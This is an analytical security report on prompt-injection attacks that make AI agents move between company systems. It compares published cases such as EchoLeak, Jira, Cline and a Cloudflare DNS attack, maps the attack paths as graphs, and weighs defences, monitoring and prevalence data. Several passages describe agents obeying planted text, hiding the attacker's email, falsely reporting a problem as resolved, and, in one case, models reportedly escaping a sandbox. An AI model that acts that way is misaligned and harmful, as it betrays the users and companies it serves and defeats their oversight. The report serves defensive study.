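An attacker who wants to steal data also needs an exit channel, a way to send the data somewhere the attacker can read it. Changing a record doesn't require one.

An attack fails if any of these conditions is false. Companies can rarely stop outsiders from writing or agents from reading, because inboxes and support portals exist for that purpose, and nobody can yet make a model reliably ignore planted text. The most practical defenses are therefore to limit the agent's authority and strengthen the checks on its tool calls.

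### How the cases compare

"Cloudflare" in the table is Tenet's attack through blocked web requests, and "AGENTS.md" is the file that Forever Security found on a customer's computer.

| Case | Who can write the text | Why the agent reads it | Did the text change what the agent did? | What the agent can reach | Did an outside check stop it? | Exit channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Anyone who can email an employee | Copilot's search selects the email | Yes, in tests | The employee's mail and files, and a page that loads images | No, although there were several | An image address on a Microsoft domain |
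| Jira | Anyone who can file a ticket | An engineer handles the ticket with an assistant | Yes, in a demonstration | Internal records, and replies to customers | No | The attacker's own ticket |
| Prowler | An intruder who can edit cloud tags | An engineer asks about scan results | Yes, in a test | Read-only tools | No, but the call was harmless | None shown |
| Cloudflare | Anyone who can send a web request | Someone asks for a review of the firewall log | Yes, in tests | DNS settings | No | Not needed |
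| Cline | Anyone with a GitHub account | A job runs the agent on new issues | Yes, in a copy; unproven in the real compromise | A shell and, through a shared cache, the release job | No | The attacker's own code |
| AGENTS.md | Unknown, possibly a website | The agent loads the file as instructions | Yes, on a customer's computer | A shell | Yes, monitoring software blocked the installation | Not needed to install malware |
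| ServiceNow | A user who can only file tickets | An administrator has an agent work on the ticket | Yes, in a test | The administrator's access, through a second agent | No | The attacker's own ticket |

The cases differ most in what the attacker needs at the start. In some, an outsider can start by sending an email or a web request, but the ServiceNow attacker needs an account, and the attacker in Orca Security's scenario has already broken into the company's cloud. The same weakness can therefore let an outsider in or help an intruder reach more systems.

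They also differ in how long the attacker has to wait. Cline's agent ran automatically on new issues, but most of the others needed a request from an employee.

The Prowler test did not meet the fourth condition, because the assistant had no authority over a serious sink. The AGENTS.md attack met the first four conditions but not the fifth, because separate software blocked the installation without needing to determine who wrote the file or whether the model had been fooled.

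### What counts as a check outside the model

Most of these systems did check permissions. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* separates two kinds of check that developers often treat as one. A capability gate determines which tools an agent may use. Per-call authorisation determines whether the agent may make a particular call, with its specific values, for this user and session. An agent with a refund tool passes the capability gate no matter which bank account it names for the refund.

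The paper examines the public code of three toolkits for building agents: LangChain and its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. All three have capability gates by default, but none checks the values in each call by default and refuses anything a policy doesn't permit. Developers can add such a check.

In a test on LangChain, a fixed model output proposed sending a merchant's payouts to an attacker's account. LangChain's normal code made the change in a mock payment system. When the same call went first to a program that compared the account with an approved list, the program refused it.

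An instruction in the agent's prompt is not a check of this kind. Snyk Labs (2025) describes another attack through Jira, which Marina Simakov of Zenity Labs published in August 2025. A developer has the Cursor code editor's agent read a ticket, and text planted in the ticket leads the agent to search the developer's files for credentials and send them out in a web request. The planted text describes the credentials without calling them secrets, so Snyk argues that a standing instruction not to look for secrets could fail. A program that blocked web requests to unfamiliar addresses would not depend on how the agent understood the ticket.

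Snyk lists three conditions for such a theft: a tool that reads untrusted content, a tool that reads private data, and a tool that can send data out. Willison (2025) warned of the same combination in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*. The shorter list is easier to apply, but Snyk goes too far in saying that any system that meets it is vulnerable, because the model may refuse or an outside check may stop the call. The list also doesn't cover the Cloudflare attack, which did harm by changing the DNS records and stole no data.

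### Drawing the conditions as a graph

With more than a few agents, the conditions are hard to check from a list of permissions. A directed graph makes this easier. Its nodes are sources, agents, stores and sinks, and each edge represents "can read", "can write" or "can call".

The arrows follow the direction of influence. If an agent can read a ticket, the arrow runs from the ticket to the agent, because the ticket's text may affect the agent. If the agent can write to a database, the arrow runs from the agent to the database. A direct message between agents works like a small store that one agent writes to and the other reads from.

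The security question is then whether an outsider can write to any source from which the arrows lead to a sink. A standard graph search can check this quickly, even for a large company.

A "can read" edge belongs in the graph only if the text enters a model's context. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* distinguishes files that enter a model's context from files that don't. A backup program can copy a hostile document without acting on it, but an agent that reads the copy may change its plans. The backup is still relevant to the graph because it carries the text to another store.

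### Two agents and a wiki

Suppose a company has two agents. Agent A reads public support tickets and writes summaries of common problems on the internal wiki. Agent B helps the IT department. It looks up procedures on the wiki and can change staff accounts, for example by resetting a password or assigning a role.

An outsider files a ticket that describes a false procedure for restoring account access. Agent A includes it in a wiki page. Weeks later, an IT worker asks agent B to fix an account problem, and agent B finds the page and follows it. The path is:

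outsider → public ticket → agent A → wiki → agent B → staff accounts

A reviewer who examined the agents one at a time could approve both. Agent A reads public text but can't change accounts, and agent B can change accounts but reads only internal text. The reviewer would see the path from public text to account changes only by putting both agents' permissions in one graph.

*AI agents are exposing a security gap* (RK, 2026) describes a shorter path, in which a model passes its summary of an untrusted document straight to an agent that can write to a production system. Influence through the wiki is harder to notice because the agents never communicate directly, and different departments may run them.

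Removing any one of the five edges breaks the path, but each removal has a cost and may leave something behind.

| Edge removed | What the company gives up | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider → public ticket | Support tickets from the public | Agent A may still read old tickets |
| Public ticket → agent A | Automatic summaries of tickets | The false procedure may already be on the wiki |
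| Agent A → wiki | Automatic wiki updates | An employee may paste in agent A's summary |
| Wiki → agent B | Agent B's access to written procedures | An employee may read the page and repeat its advice to agent B |
| Agent B → staff accounts | Automatic account changes | Agent B may recommend a harmful change to an employee |

Removing an edge stops new text from crossing it but doesn't remove earlier text from the stores further along. If the company blocks agent A from reading tickets today, agent B can still read the page that agent A wrote last month. Employees can also restore a missing edge without realising it, so a complete graph would include people as nodes.

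Most companies would also have more than one path. If agent A also posts its summaries in a chat channel that agent B reads, removing either wiki edge leaves the chat path open. To block both paths, the company would need to remove an edge they share, such as agent B's access to staff accounts, or one edge from each. In graph theory, such a set of edges is a cut.

### If the wiki page keeps a provenance label

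If the company wants to keep every edge, it could put a condition on the last one. The wiki page would carry a provenance label, a record kept outside the model of where the text came from and how far to trust it. The software that saves agent A's page would record on the label that agent A had read a public ticket. When agent B later proposed an account change based on that page, another program would check the label and refuse the call.

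Without the label, the page looks like any other internal document. Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, studied a similar problem in agents' long-term memory. An agent reads outside text, a model condenses it into a note, and the note later looks like part of the user's own history. This happened to 96 to 100 per cent of the notes in one group of tests, where the model had no instructions to keep track of sources.

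Xu and colleagues propose that rewriting should never increase a text's authority. A claim should have no more authority than the least trusted source that supports it:

authority of a claim ≤ lowest authority among its supporting sources

If agent A's page combines the false procedure with a passage from the staff manual, the passage keeps the manual's level of trust, while the procedure keeps that of a public ticket. Under the policy Xu and colleagues tested, agent B could use the procedure when looking something up, but could change an account because of it only if a user had confirmed that specific change. A claim with no label would get the lowest level of trust.

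This requires the software to track which source supports each claim. A single label for the whole page is simpler, but it would lower the manual's passage to the ticket's trust level and could stop agent B from doing legitimate work. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) treats this as an unsolved problem. Labels can disappear when models paraphrase and combine text, but marking everything derived from an untrusted source as untrusted could prevent much of an agent's useful work.

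The label has to record what agent A read, as well as what it copied. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) points out that untrusted text can also influence an agent through its intermediate decisions. For example, a ticket might lead agent A to leave a warning out of the wiki page. None of the ticket's words would appear on the page, but the ticket would still have affected agent B.

The label must also carry over from the first agent's run to the second's. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) builds a graph while an agent runs and counts how many untrusted retrievals in a row contributed to a value in a tool call. Two or more suggest that an injection has passed through intermediaries. But each graph covers a single run, so agent B's graph would start at the wiki page and miss the ticket unless the page carried a record of the ticket.

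A label also has no effect unless a program uses it to refuse calls. *Can Agents Trust Their Skills?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied skills, which are installable packages of instructions and code that prepare an agent for a task. Where agent software considered a skill's origin at all, it used the origin to grant permission. For instance, OpenClaw has a setting that lets programs bundled with an installed skill run without asking the user.

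The attacker must also be unable to influence the program's rules. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* requires that no part of the policy come from a model's output, even indirectly. If the list of accounts agent B may change were on a wiki page that agent A could edit, the outsider might be able to influence both the proposed change and the rule meant to block it.

### Trust bridges and toxic combinations

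Much of this account builds on earlier descriptions, including Schneider's "trust bridge", which in the graph is a path from a source to a sink through one agent. Cline's triage agent is an example, because it read issues filed by strangers and could run shell commands.

Schneider recommends that no single agent have access to both low-trust input and high-trust output. The two agents in the wiki example already meet that requirement, so it would not remove the path on its own. Schneider's other advice does cover the wiki, because Schneider also lists memory, summaries and handovers between agents as places where untrusted text can spread, and recommends enforcing policy at the sinks.

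Schneider credits the term "toxic combinations" to Pillar Security, an AI security company. *Addressing Vertical Agentic Risks with Taint Analysis* (Sarig, 2025) explains Pillar's idea with the example of an agent that can read a company's Slack messages and write to its code on GitHub. Each tool seems fairly safe on its own, but a message from a disgruntled employee or a hijacked account could lead an agent with both to add malicious code.

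Taint analysis, the method in Sarig's title, marks untrusted data and follows it to see whether it reaches a sensitive operation. The same method applies to the wiki example, but there the dangerous combination spans two agents and a store, so a company that looked only for toxic combinations of tools within each agent would miss it.

Five weeks before Sarig's post, Invariant Labs (2025), a research division of the security company Snyk, published a graph-based method called "toxic flow analysis". It maps the possible sequences of tools and labels each tool by its level of trust, the sensitivity of its data and whether it can send data out. Invariant argues that a security team must consider every combination of tools, which would mean 1,024 combinations for an agent with ten. But to find out whether a path exists, it is enough to check the agent with all its tools, because adding a tool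 never removes a path. Checking smaller combinations helps when deciding which tools to remove.

### What a path does not show

A path from low-trust text to a privileged tool shows that influence is possible, but not how likely it is. The model may refuse, the agent may never retrieve the text, or a check may stop the call. *Beyond Predefined Sinks* (Cui, 2026) presents a program that maps agents' code as a graph and reflects this uncertainty by giving many of the edges names that begin with "may".

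Cui explains why with three agent tools that contain the same command-running operation. One passes the agent's input to the operation, another replaces the input with a fixed value, and the third includes a list of permitted commands. A map that recorded only the operation would show all three as equally dangerous.

Cui then tried to reproduce 22 sensitive behaviours found in real projects. One was a confirmed vulnerability, one was awaiting disclosure, and guards kept the other 20 from qualifying as vulnerabilities under the test conditions. Twenty-two cases are too few to give a general rate, but they show why a company shouldn't count every path as a security flaw.

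Wang and colleagues traced the code of 11 open-source agents and found 1,566 possible paths from a skill's contents to a sensitive operation. They then ran the agents with test skills that contained a unique marker, checked whether the marker reached the operation, and separately checked for harm. They confirmed 104 vulnerabilities. Dividing 104 by 1,566 doesn't give the probability of an attack, because many paths led to the same functions and a failed test doesn't prove that a path is safe.

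A plain graph is also poorly suited to data theft. Each edge means that one node can influence another by itself, but theft requires several things together. An agent that reads public tickets and sends email has a path from an outsider to an outgoing message, yet it can't leak private data if it has none. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, uses a hypergraph, in which a single edge can start from several nodes and applies only when all of them are present. For data theft, that edge could be:

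{attacker's text, private data, exit channel} → data leak

Spera proves that two agents can reach a forbidden result by pooling their capabilities even if neither could reach it alone, and that this cannot happen in a plain graph. In Spera's model, the edges are fixed and the agents pool only the capabilities they start with. In the wiki example, agents A and B each add new edges that join to form the path, so a plain graph was enough to find the danger without contradicting Spera's result.

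These joint requirements are common in ordinary work. Spera found that 42.6 per cent of 900 recorded tasks from public benchmarks included a step that needed several capabilities at once.

The graph can also be missing edges, such as the one through Cline's shared cache or those between agents that ServiceNow had grouped automatically. Some edges depend on who is using the agent, as in AppOmni's ServiceNow test.

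An edge also doesn't show how much weight the agent gives to the text it receives by that route. When Wang and colleagues supplied the text of their test skills as direct prompts, only 33 of the 104 vulnerabilities remained exploitable. The comparison favours skills, because the researchers had developed the attacks for that route. But the text and the sinks were the same, and both routes into the agent would appear in a plain graph as the same kind of arrow.

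## How this differs from a conventional intrusion

A security team investigating a conventional intrusion usually looks for a machine the intruder controls or a credential the intruder has stolen. Semantic lateral movement may involve neither. This affects which records show the attack and what the company must do to end it.

### Three ways across a boundary

| | Network movement | Identity movement | Semantic movement |
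|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker must control | A machine that can connect to the target | A working credential | Text that an agent will read |
| What crosses the boundary | Traffic that exploits a flaw | A request carrying the stolen credential | A request the agent makes with its own access |
| Records most likely to show it | Network traffic, and new programs running on the target | Logins and requests, with their times and addresses | What the agent read, and which tools it called |
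| How reliably it repeats | Usually well, on machines with the same flaw and set-up | Almost always, until the credential expires or someone revokes it | Unevenly, depending on the model, the wording and the rest of the context |
| How to contain it | Isolate the machine and fix the flaw | Revoke the credential and end its sessions | Pause the agent, remove the text and its copies, and reverse what the agent did |

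The uneven results are a nuisance for the attacker. An intruder who tries a stolen token finds out at once whether it works, but someone who plants text may hear nothing for weeks and have no way to tell whether the agent refused the instructions or never read them.

Uneven results also make incidents harder to investigate. If an investigator tests a suspicious ticket by giving it to the agent again and the agent ignores it, that proves little, because the model's output is partly random, the context will have changed, and the vendor may have updated the model. The investigator therefore needs a record of the original session.

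Containment is slower too. Revoking the agent's credential stops the attack, but it also stops all the agent's legitimate work. Nobody stole the credential, so issuing a new one doesn't fix the problem, and the agent may read the attacker's text again when it restarts. That text may also have spread to summaries, wiki pages or the agent's memory.

### Stolen tokens from an AI chat product

In August 2025, attackers took customer records from the Salesforce accounts of hundreds of companies through Drift, an AI chat product from the sales-software company Salesloft. Companies use Drift to talk to visitors on their websites, and many had connected it to Salesforce. For that connection, Drift held OAuth tokens, which let one service use another without a password.

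The attackers had gained access to Salesloft's GitHub account months earlier. They later got into Drift's cloud environment and took the tokens. For about ten days they used the tokens to query customers' Salesforce accounts, and they searched the stolen records for passwords and cloud keys.

The movement in this breach was identity-based, although the breach centred on an AI product. The attackers' own software sent the queries, and Salesforce accepted them because the tokens were valid. Drift's language model had no part in that decision, so the theft would have worked just as well if Drift had been an app without AI.

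In ForcedLeak, the Salesforce flaw that Noma found the same summer, the target was also customer records in Salesforce, but the outsider never held a token. If Salesforce's agent had ignored the text in the web form, the outsider would have got nothing.

One test for a doubtful case is whether the attack would still have worked if no model had acted on the attacker's text. Drift would have, but ForcedLeak would not. An attack with several stages can need a separate answer for each. In the Cline path, the first step, in which the agent runs a command, requires a model to act on the attacker's text, but the later steps do not.

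The investigations would also have differed. Salesforce's logs recorded the Drift attackers' queries under the name of a trusted application, but the queries came from unfamiliar IP addresses and software, which customers could search for. The attackers deleted some of their query jobs, but the logs remained intact. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens, which cut off that route for every customer at once. Customers still had to replace any passwords and keys in the stolen records.

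In an attack like ForcedLeak, the queries come from the company's own agent, so investigators have no unfamiliar address to search for. Revoking the agent's access would leave the planted enquiry in the database.

AI agents can also be the intruders. *The model may not be your biggest risk* (Lorica, 2026) describes how, in July 2026, OpenAI models left a test sandbox, reportedly by exploiting an unknown flaw, and compromised production systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The incident counts as network and identity movement because it involved exploits and harvested credentials, even though no human carried it out.

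### The kill chain, ATT&CK and ATLAS

Security teams use shared frameworks to describe attacks, and the three best known handle this pattern differently. The oldest is the Cyber Kill Chain, which analysts at the defence company Lockheed Martin published in 2011. It divides an intrusion into seven stages: reconnaissance, weaponisation, delivery, exploitation, installation, command and control, and actions on objectives. In this model, a defender who breaks any one stage stops the attack.

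MITRE's ATT&CK and ATLAS both group techniques under tactics, which are the attacker's goals at different points in an attack. The table gives one reasonable way to classify the Jira attack in all three.

| Step in the Jira attack | Kill chain stage | ATT&CK tactic | ATLAS tactic |
|---|---|---|---|
| The outsider finds a public support portal | Reconnaissance | Reconnaissance | Reconnaissance |
| The outsider writes the instructions | Weaponisation | Resource Development | Resource Development |
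| The outsider files the ticket | Delivery | Initial Access | Initial Access |
| The assistant follows the instructions | Exploitation | Execution | Execution |
| The assistant collects internal records | Actions on objectives | Collection | Lateral Movement, Collection |
| The assistant writes them into the ticket | Actions on objectives | Exfiltration | Exfiltration |

The table omits two kill chain stages, installation and command and control. The outsider doesn't need to install anything or keep a channel open for further commands, because the agent already has the necessary tools. A company that relies on detecting malware or its traffic would therefore miss the attack. Some cases do include a step that resembles installation. The Cline path leaves files in a cache, and the AGENTS.md attack changes Codex's settings.

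The kill chain also has no separate stage for lateral movement, which its creators included in the "actions on objectives" stage. Brodt and colleagues made lateral movement its own stage in their version for prompt-based attacks.

ATT&CK has covered prompt injection as a technique only since version 20, released on 13 October 2026. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), that version added AI-focused techniques for company systems. Rees's *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix*, a study guide that reproduces the catalogue, lists direct and indirect prompt injection as new entries under Execution. The security writer 三村 (2026) reports in *MITRE ATT&CK v20公開、AI悪用・MFA回避の攻撃手法を追加* that the release also covers data theft through AI agents.

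Filing prompt injection under Execution makes sense because the term describes how the attacker gets the agent to act. It doesn't specify where the effect occurs, so an incident report that only names the technique would not show whether the attacker reached anything they couldn't already reach. The outsider in the Jira attack did, unlike the job candidate with the doctored CV.

The crossing fits poorly under ATT&CK's Lateral Movement tactic, the obvious place to record it, because the tactic's wording is about entering and controlling remote systems. In the Jira attack, the outsider never enters Jira's internal side and controls at most one reply.

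"AI-related" is also a broad label in these catalogues. The same ATT&CK release adds an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure, so a count of AI-related entries would mix attacks that use AI with attacks on a company's own agents.

ATLAS has a lateral movement tactic, though articles from March 2026 disagree about this. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), the catalogue's data file for release 2026.07, lists Lateral Movement as the eleventh of 16 tactics, between Discovery and Collection, and gives its creation date as 27 October 2025. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) counted only 15 tactics in version 5.0.0, from the same month, and Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* dates the increase to version 5.1.0, in November. Anyone who said in March that the tactic didn't exist was probably working from the older release or a summary of it.

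ATLAS fits the pattern more closely than ATT&CK does. It links three main techniques to Lateral Movement: phishing, the use of authentication material such as access tokens, and AI agent tool invocation, in which an attacker uses an agent's access to its tools. Tool invocation describes the crossing in the Jira attack well. MITRE also links it to Execution and Privilege Escalation, because the same call can serve several of the attacker's goals.

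ATLAS puts an agent's tool calls and stolen tokens under the same tactic, lateral movement. The tactic therefore includes semantic movement, but ATLAS does not divide it into network, identity and semantic kinds. The tactic's description is also mainly about AI infrastructure, whereas in most of the documented cases the systems at risk were ordinary business software.

MITRE grades the evidence for each technique in ATLAS, which is useful in a field with many demonstrations and few known victims. A technique is "feasible" if it has worked in a research setting, "demonstrated" if it has worked in an exercise or demonstration on a realistic system, and "realized" if a threat actor has used it in a real incident. The public evidence for EchoLeak and the Jira attack would rate as "demonstrated". Each grade applies only to a technique, so a "realized" grade doesn't mean that attackers have used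 every path that includes that technique.

### Is it a third kind of movement?

Orca Security and Schneider argue that movement through agents is a third kind of lateral movement, alongside network and identity movement. Schneider distinguishes it from credential abuse because the attacker never touches the agent's credentials and instead influences how the agent uses them.

This difference is real but not new. Hardy's compiler user never held the compiler's permission to write to the billing file. In server-side request forgery, a server may use its own access on behalf of an attacker who has none. A malicious web page can make a visitor's browser send a request to another site where the visitor is logged in, an attack that web developers have dealt with since the early 2000s. If never holding the credential were enough to define a third kind of movement, that kind would predate AI agents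 by decades.

Schneider calls the agent case a confused-deputy attack, so the two sides agree on more of the mechanism than their labels suggest. Schneider's better argument is that agents are the first technology to combine three properties: they have access to many systems, act without approval at each boundary, and take instructions in ordinary language.

Ordinary automation software has had the first two properties for years. A company can have a program copy web enquiries into a customer database and then send an email, with nobody approving each step. A customer who types a request into the enquiry form can't make that program do anything its developer didn't build it to do, but may be able to make an agent use any of its tools. The third property is most of what is new, and it makes the first two much more dangerous.

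Schneider also claims support from "six independent organizations" said to have reached the same conclusion. These amount to four separate sources, because two are projects from OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security, and two are frameworks associated with the Cloud Security Alliance. The others are ATLAS and an academic paper by Jiang and colleagues. Recognising that agents can spread an attack between systems is also a weaker claim than saying that this is a new kind of movement. One of the OWASP categories Schneider cites, "Identity & Privilege Abuse", sounds closer to the critics' view.

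Schneider doesn't always keep to the narrow definition either. Schneider's examples of a bridge include a flaw in mcp-atlassian, a server that connects agents to Jira and Confluence. An attacker without a login could steal cloud credentials by sending the server a web request. This works without a model reading anything, so it is a conventional exploit followed by credential theft.

By contrast, Cosgrove (2026) argues in *AI agents don't create new risk. They inherit it* that agents amplify existing risks through the access they inherit. Some experts similarly criticized Mohiuddin's "protocol pivoting" as prompt injection with more steps.

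The documented cases partly support the critics. Orca's planted tags had little effect because Prowler's assistant could do little, and Tenet's attack on Cloudflare needed an agent with write access to the settings. In both cases, permissions mattered more than any new kind of movement. Cline's triage agent also had shell access it didn't need.

The permissions an attacker exploits may be ones the agent needs to be useful, so the term "excess permissions" can be misleading. A support engineer's assistant needs to read customers' tickets, look up internal records and reply, and the Jira attack requires nothing else. The ServiceNow agents ran with an administrator's access because an administrator was using them. A reviewer who checked whether each permission had a purpose could have approved all of these.

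"Prompt injection with more steps" is also an accurate description, but an incomplete one, because most of the harm comes from the extra steps. A model that follows a planted instruction to talk like a pirate may have made exactly the same mistake as one that follows an instruction to change DNS records.

On balance, the critics are right about the mechanism, but companies do have to respond differently, as Orca and Schneider argue. Calling it a third kind of movement helps sort incidents, because it prompts investigators to check what the agent read before they spend days looking for a stolen password. The label is much less convincing as a claim that attackers have discovered a new principle.

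### What monitoring can see

Schneider writes that a SIEM, which collects logs from across a company and raises alerts, "wouldn't have flagged any" of the Cline compromise. Schneider also writes that in Orca's two cases "traditional security controls saw nothing", with no network anomalies, stolen credentials or suspicious changes of privilege in the logs.

Orca's work can't support that second claim. The Open Mercato case was only a hypothesis, and the Prowler test didn't test a company's monitoring. In a real attack of that kind, the intruder would first have to edit a server's tag, and Amazon's cloud can record who did so. It would at least be unusual for a program that divides up costs to suddenly write several sentences into a tag.

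The Cline compromise also left traces, in the failed nightly jobs and the unauthorised package's metadata. Standard alerts may well have missed both, but Khan used the failed jobs to work out what had probably happened.

Conventional intruders can be hard to spot too. MITRE notes in its description of lateral movement that an intruder who uses legitimate credentials with tools already on the system may be stealthier than one who installs new software. The Drift attackers did something similar when they queried Salesforce as a trusted application.

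The claim is defensible only for tools that watch for strange connections or failed logins, which are likely to miss an agent using its normal connections and its own login. Schneider assumes that other records can help, and recommends logging five things for every action an agent takes. In the Jira attack, those records would contain the following.

| Record | What it would contain |
|---|---|
| Where the input came from | A customer's ticket, labelled as low-trust |
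| The tool call | A search of internal records and then a reply, with the values used and the size of each result |
| The policy decision | Whether a rule allowed the reply, and why |
| Human approval | Whether the engineer approved the reply |
| Effects on other systems | Internal data written into a field the customer can read |

With these records, an investigator could reconstruct the attack fairly easily. The ticket contained instructions, the assistant then searched for records unrelated to the customer's problem, and the results went into the reply. A network tool would have recorded only the assistant's routine connections to Jira.

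Catching the attack while it happens is harder, because the assistant also reads tickets, searches internal records and replies in normal sessions. An alert on that sequence would go off constantly, so the monitoring software would have to assess whether the search was related to the ticket.

Schneider suggests learning what each agent normally does and raising an alert when that changes, for instance when a cloud security agent starts to query personnel data. This should work best for an agent with a narrow job. Copilot answers questions about anything in an employee's mail and files, so almost no request would look unusual. An attacker can also stay within the agent's normal pattern, for example as a customer asking a refunds agent for a refund.

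Watching the result of an attack is sometimes easier. In the Cloudflare attack, the agent changes the company's DNS records, which anyone can look up from outside. A program that regularly compared them with an approved list would detect the change without any information about the agent. This check wouldn't prevent the change, and a similar check wouldn't detect data theft, because copying a record doesn't alter it.

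The records also need enough information to be linked to each other. Schneider observes that security tools typically watch one part of a system, while these attacks pass through several, including the input, the model's reasoning, tools, stored data and other agents. In the two-agent version of the shop, the refunds agent's log would show a request from the orders agent but nothing about a customer. The investigator could trace the request back to the customer only if both logs included the same task number or an equivalent identifier.

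The log should keep the text as the agent read it, because an attacker can edit or delete a comment later. It shouldn't rely on the agent's account. Copilot followed an instruction not to cite the attacker's email, and the agent in the Cloudflare attack reported the problem as resolved.

Keeping that much text creates its own risks, because the log becomes another store of private company data and contains whatever the attacker wrote. If the company then has a security agent review the log, that agent will also read the planted instructions, and it may have more authority than the agent that read them first.

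If the agent runs on a vendor's servers, as in EchoLeak and ShadowLeak, the company may not hold the records and can investigate only what the vendor chooses to log and share.

Companies seem unsure whether their records could show that an agent caused an incident. Stojan (2026), in *When an AI agent acts on its own, who answers for it?*, reports a February survey of 300 enterprise leaders by Arkose Labs, in which only 26 per cent were very confident that they could prove this. The survey measured confidence, so some of the other 74 per cent may have better logs than they think. Arkose also sells protection against online fraud and benefits if companies worry about agents.

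Agents that belong to someone else are harder still to investigate. Arkose examined visits by AI agents to its customers' websites, and according to Stojan, 97.7 per cent of the sessions Arkose classified as legitimate carried no verified statement of what the agent was or whom it represented. If such an agent had followed planted text, the website's owner could see from the log what it did there, but someone else would hold the record of what it had read beforehand.

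A company can test its records by staging an attack and asking its investigators to explain it. MITRE (2026) has been developing playbooks for such exercises, and the first scenarios include prompt injection against an organisation's chatbot. To cover semantic lateral movement, an exercise would need to continue past the chatbot's answer to the system where the agent acted, because investigators have to connect the two.

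## How often these attacks work and how often they occur

Discussions of how serious these attacks are use three kinds of number, which are easy to confuse: counts of documented cases, counts of planted instructions that researchers find in the wild, and success rates in tests. An attack that works 85 per cent of the time in a laboratory may never have been used against a real company, and the web can hold thousands of planted instructions that harm nobody.

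### A catalogue of published cases

Brodt and colleagues compiled 36 incidents and studies dated from February 2023 to January 2026. They call the cases "prominent" but give no search method or inclusion rule where they introduce the catalogue. For each case, they recorded the target, the way in, and which of the seven stages of their promptware kill chain the attack reached.

| Period | Cases | Cases with lateral movement | Share |
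|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| 2024 | 12 | 3 | 25% |
| January 2025 to January 2026 | 21 | 8 | 38% |

The individual entries add up to the same totals, so the reported rise accurately reflects what is in the catalogue. However, the paper gives the number of attacks that reached four or more stages as 21 in the abstract, 15 in the introduction and 22 in the summary table.

The rise from 25 to 38 per cent is weak evidence of a trend. The cases are not a random sample, and even in a random sample, a rise at least that large would appear by chance more than a third of the time if the true share had not changed after 2024.

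The totals also depend on how lateral movement is defined. Brodt and colleagues include two attacks that copy themselves from one user's assistant to another's, and four in which an agent misuses its permissions. They record no lateral movement for EchoLeak or ForcedLeak, but both would count if the definition covered any attack whose text takes effect somewhere the attacker has no access. A 2024 attack on Slack's AI, in which a message in a public channel exposed private messages, would count too. Using that definition would change the figures for both periods.

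The catalogue cannot give a rate of attack, however its cases are recoded, because a rate needs a denominator, such as the number of agents in use or the number of attempts against them. Researchers also tend to publish the attacks that work. More researchers were studying AI products in 2025 than in 2023, and the products had more tools to misuse, so the number of published cases would probably have grown even if no criminal had attempted an attack.

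Each entry counts once, whether it describes a laboratory test or an attack on real victims, and the catalogue has no column that separates the two. One entry involves a real loss of $47,000 from a cryptocurrency wallet controlled by an AI agent called Freysa. But the attacker wrote to the agent directly, so it wasn't an indirect injection, and Brodt and colleagues record no lateral movement in that case.

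### Planted instructions on the public web

Searching web pages for planted text avoids relying on what researchers choose to publish. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. That half covered 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website). They looked for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, then reviewed the 27,860 matches to remove tutorials, news articles and other text that only discusses such attacks.

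The researchers confirmed 12,075 planted instructions on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts, or about eight pages in every million and one host in 87,000. They found another 3,312 through Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected computers. Those searches returned only matching results, so they add examples but don't help estimate how common the practice is.

The table shows the aims of all 15,387 instructions. Some had more than one, so the numbers add up to more than the total.

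| Aim | Instructions | Typical content |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupting AI systems | 8,894 | A request for random numbers or repeated nonsense |
| Protecting content or personal data | 4,093 | A ban on using the page to train AI |
| Detecting AI bots | 3,096 | A request to include a particular word in a form |
| Overriding instructions, with no clear purpose | 2,632 | A new task unrelated to the page |
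| Improving a reputation | 1,521 | A request for a positive review |
| Stealing data | 13 | A request to reveal secrets |

Fewer than one in a thousand of the instructions were attempts to steal data. In the Common Crawl sample, website operators had placed 81 per cent of the instructions on their own sites. Most of this activity is a dispute between website owners and the companies whose software copies their pages, and has little to do with breaking into internal systems.

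This is only partly reassuring, because a search for known phrases finds the least disguised attacks. It would probably have missed the EchoLeak email, which didn't mention AI. Khodayari and colleagues describe their figures as a lower bound for openly worded text. They also searched public pages from Common Crawl, which doesn't include the mailbox, ticket queue and firewall log where the attacks on Copilot, Jira and Cloudflare arrived.

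The instructions that Khodayari and colleagues found tend to stay online. Of the pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 66 per cent already contained an instruction in that copy. The researchers also cite a Google analysis of Common Crawl, in which malicious injections rose 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026.

To test whether such text works, they took 100 of the planted instructions, presented each page in four formats, and asked 13 models to summarise it. The models obeyed the instruction in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6 per cent. The rate was highest for pages converted to plain text, at 3.9 per cent across all models and 8 per cent for small ones. When the models were given the page's HTML code, the rate was 1.1 per cent.

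Khodayari and colleagues explain that plain text removes the signs that an instruction was hidden from human readers. Part of the difference between plain text and HTML arose because the HTML was too long for some models, and a fifth of those runs failed. The models only had to write a summary, so the test doesn't show whether they would have acted on the instruction by calling a tool.

### Detections in company traffic

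Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) includes figures from Check Point's monitoring of some of the text that organisations send to AI systems. Detection rates for short malicious prompts stayed roughly stable in the first five months of 2026, but detections of long ones rose about fivefold between March and May. By May, these detections were "approaching 1% of observed prompts", according to Check Point Research's July summary.

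Check Point Research takes this as a sign that indirect prompt injection is growing, because planted text usually arrives inside long documents, web pages or tool outputs. That inference is based on length, and the report also says that prompts have grown longer as companies use more agents. This could increase detections in long prompts even if attackers did nothing differently.

The chart of these detections gives no sample size or false-alarm rate. A detector that wrongly flagged one harmless prompt in a hundred would produce a 1 per cent detection rate even if there were no attacks. Check Point sells AI security products, so it benefits if customers think the threat is growing.

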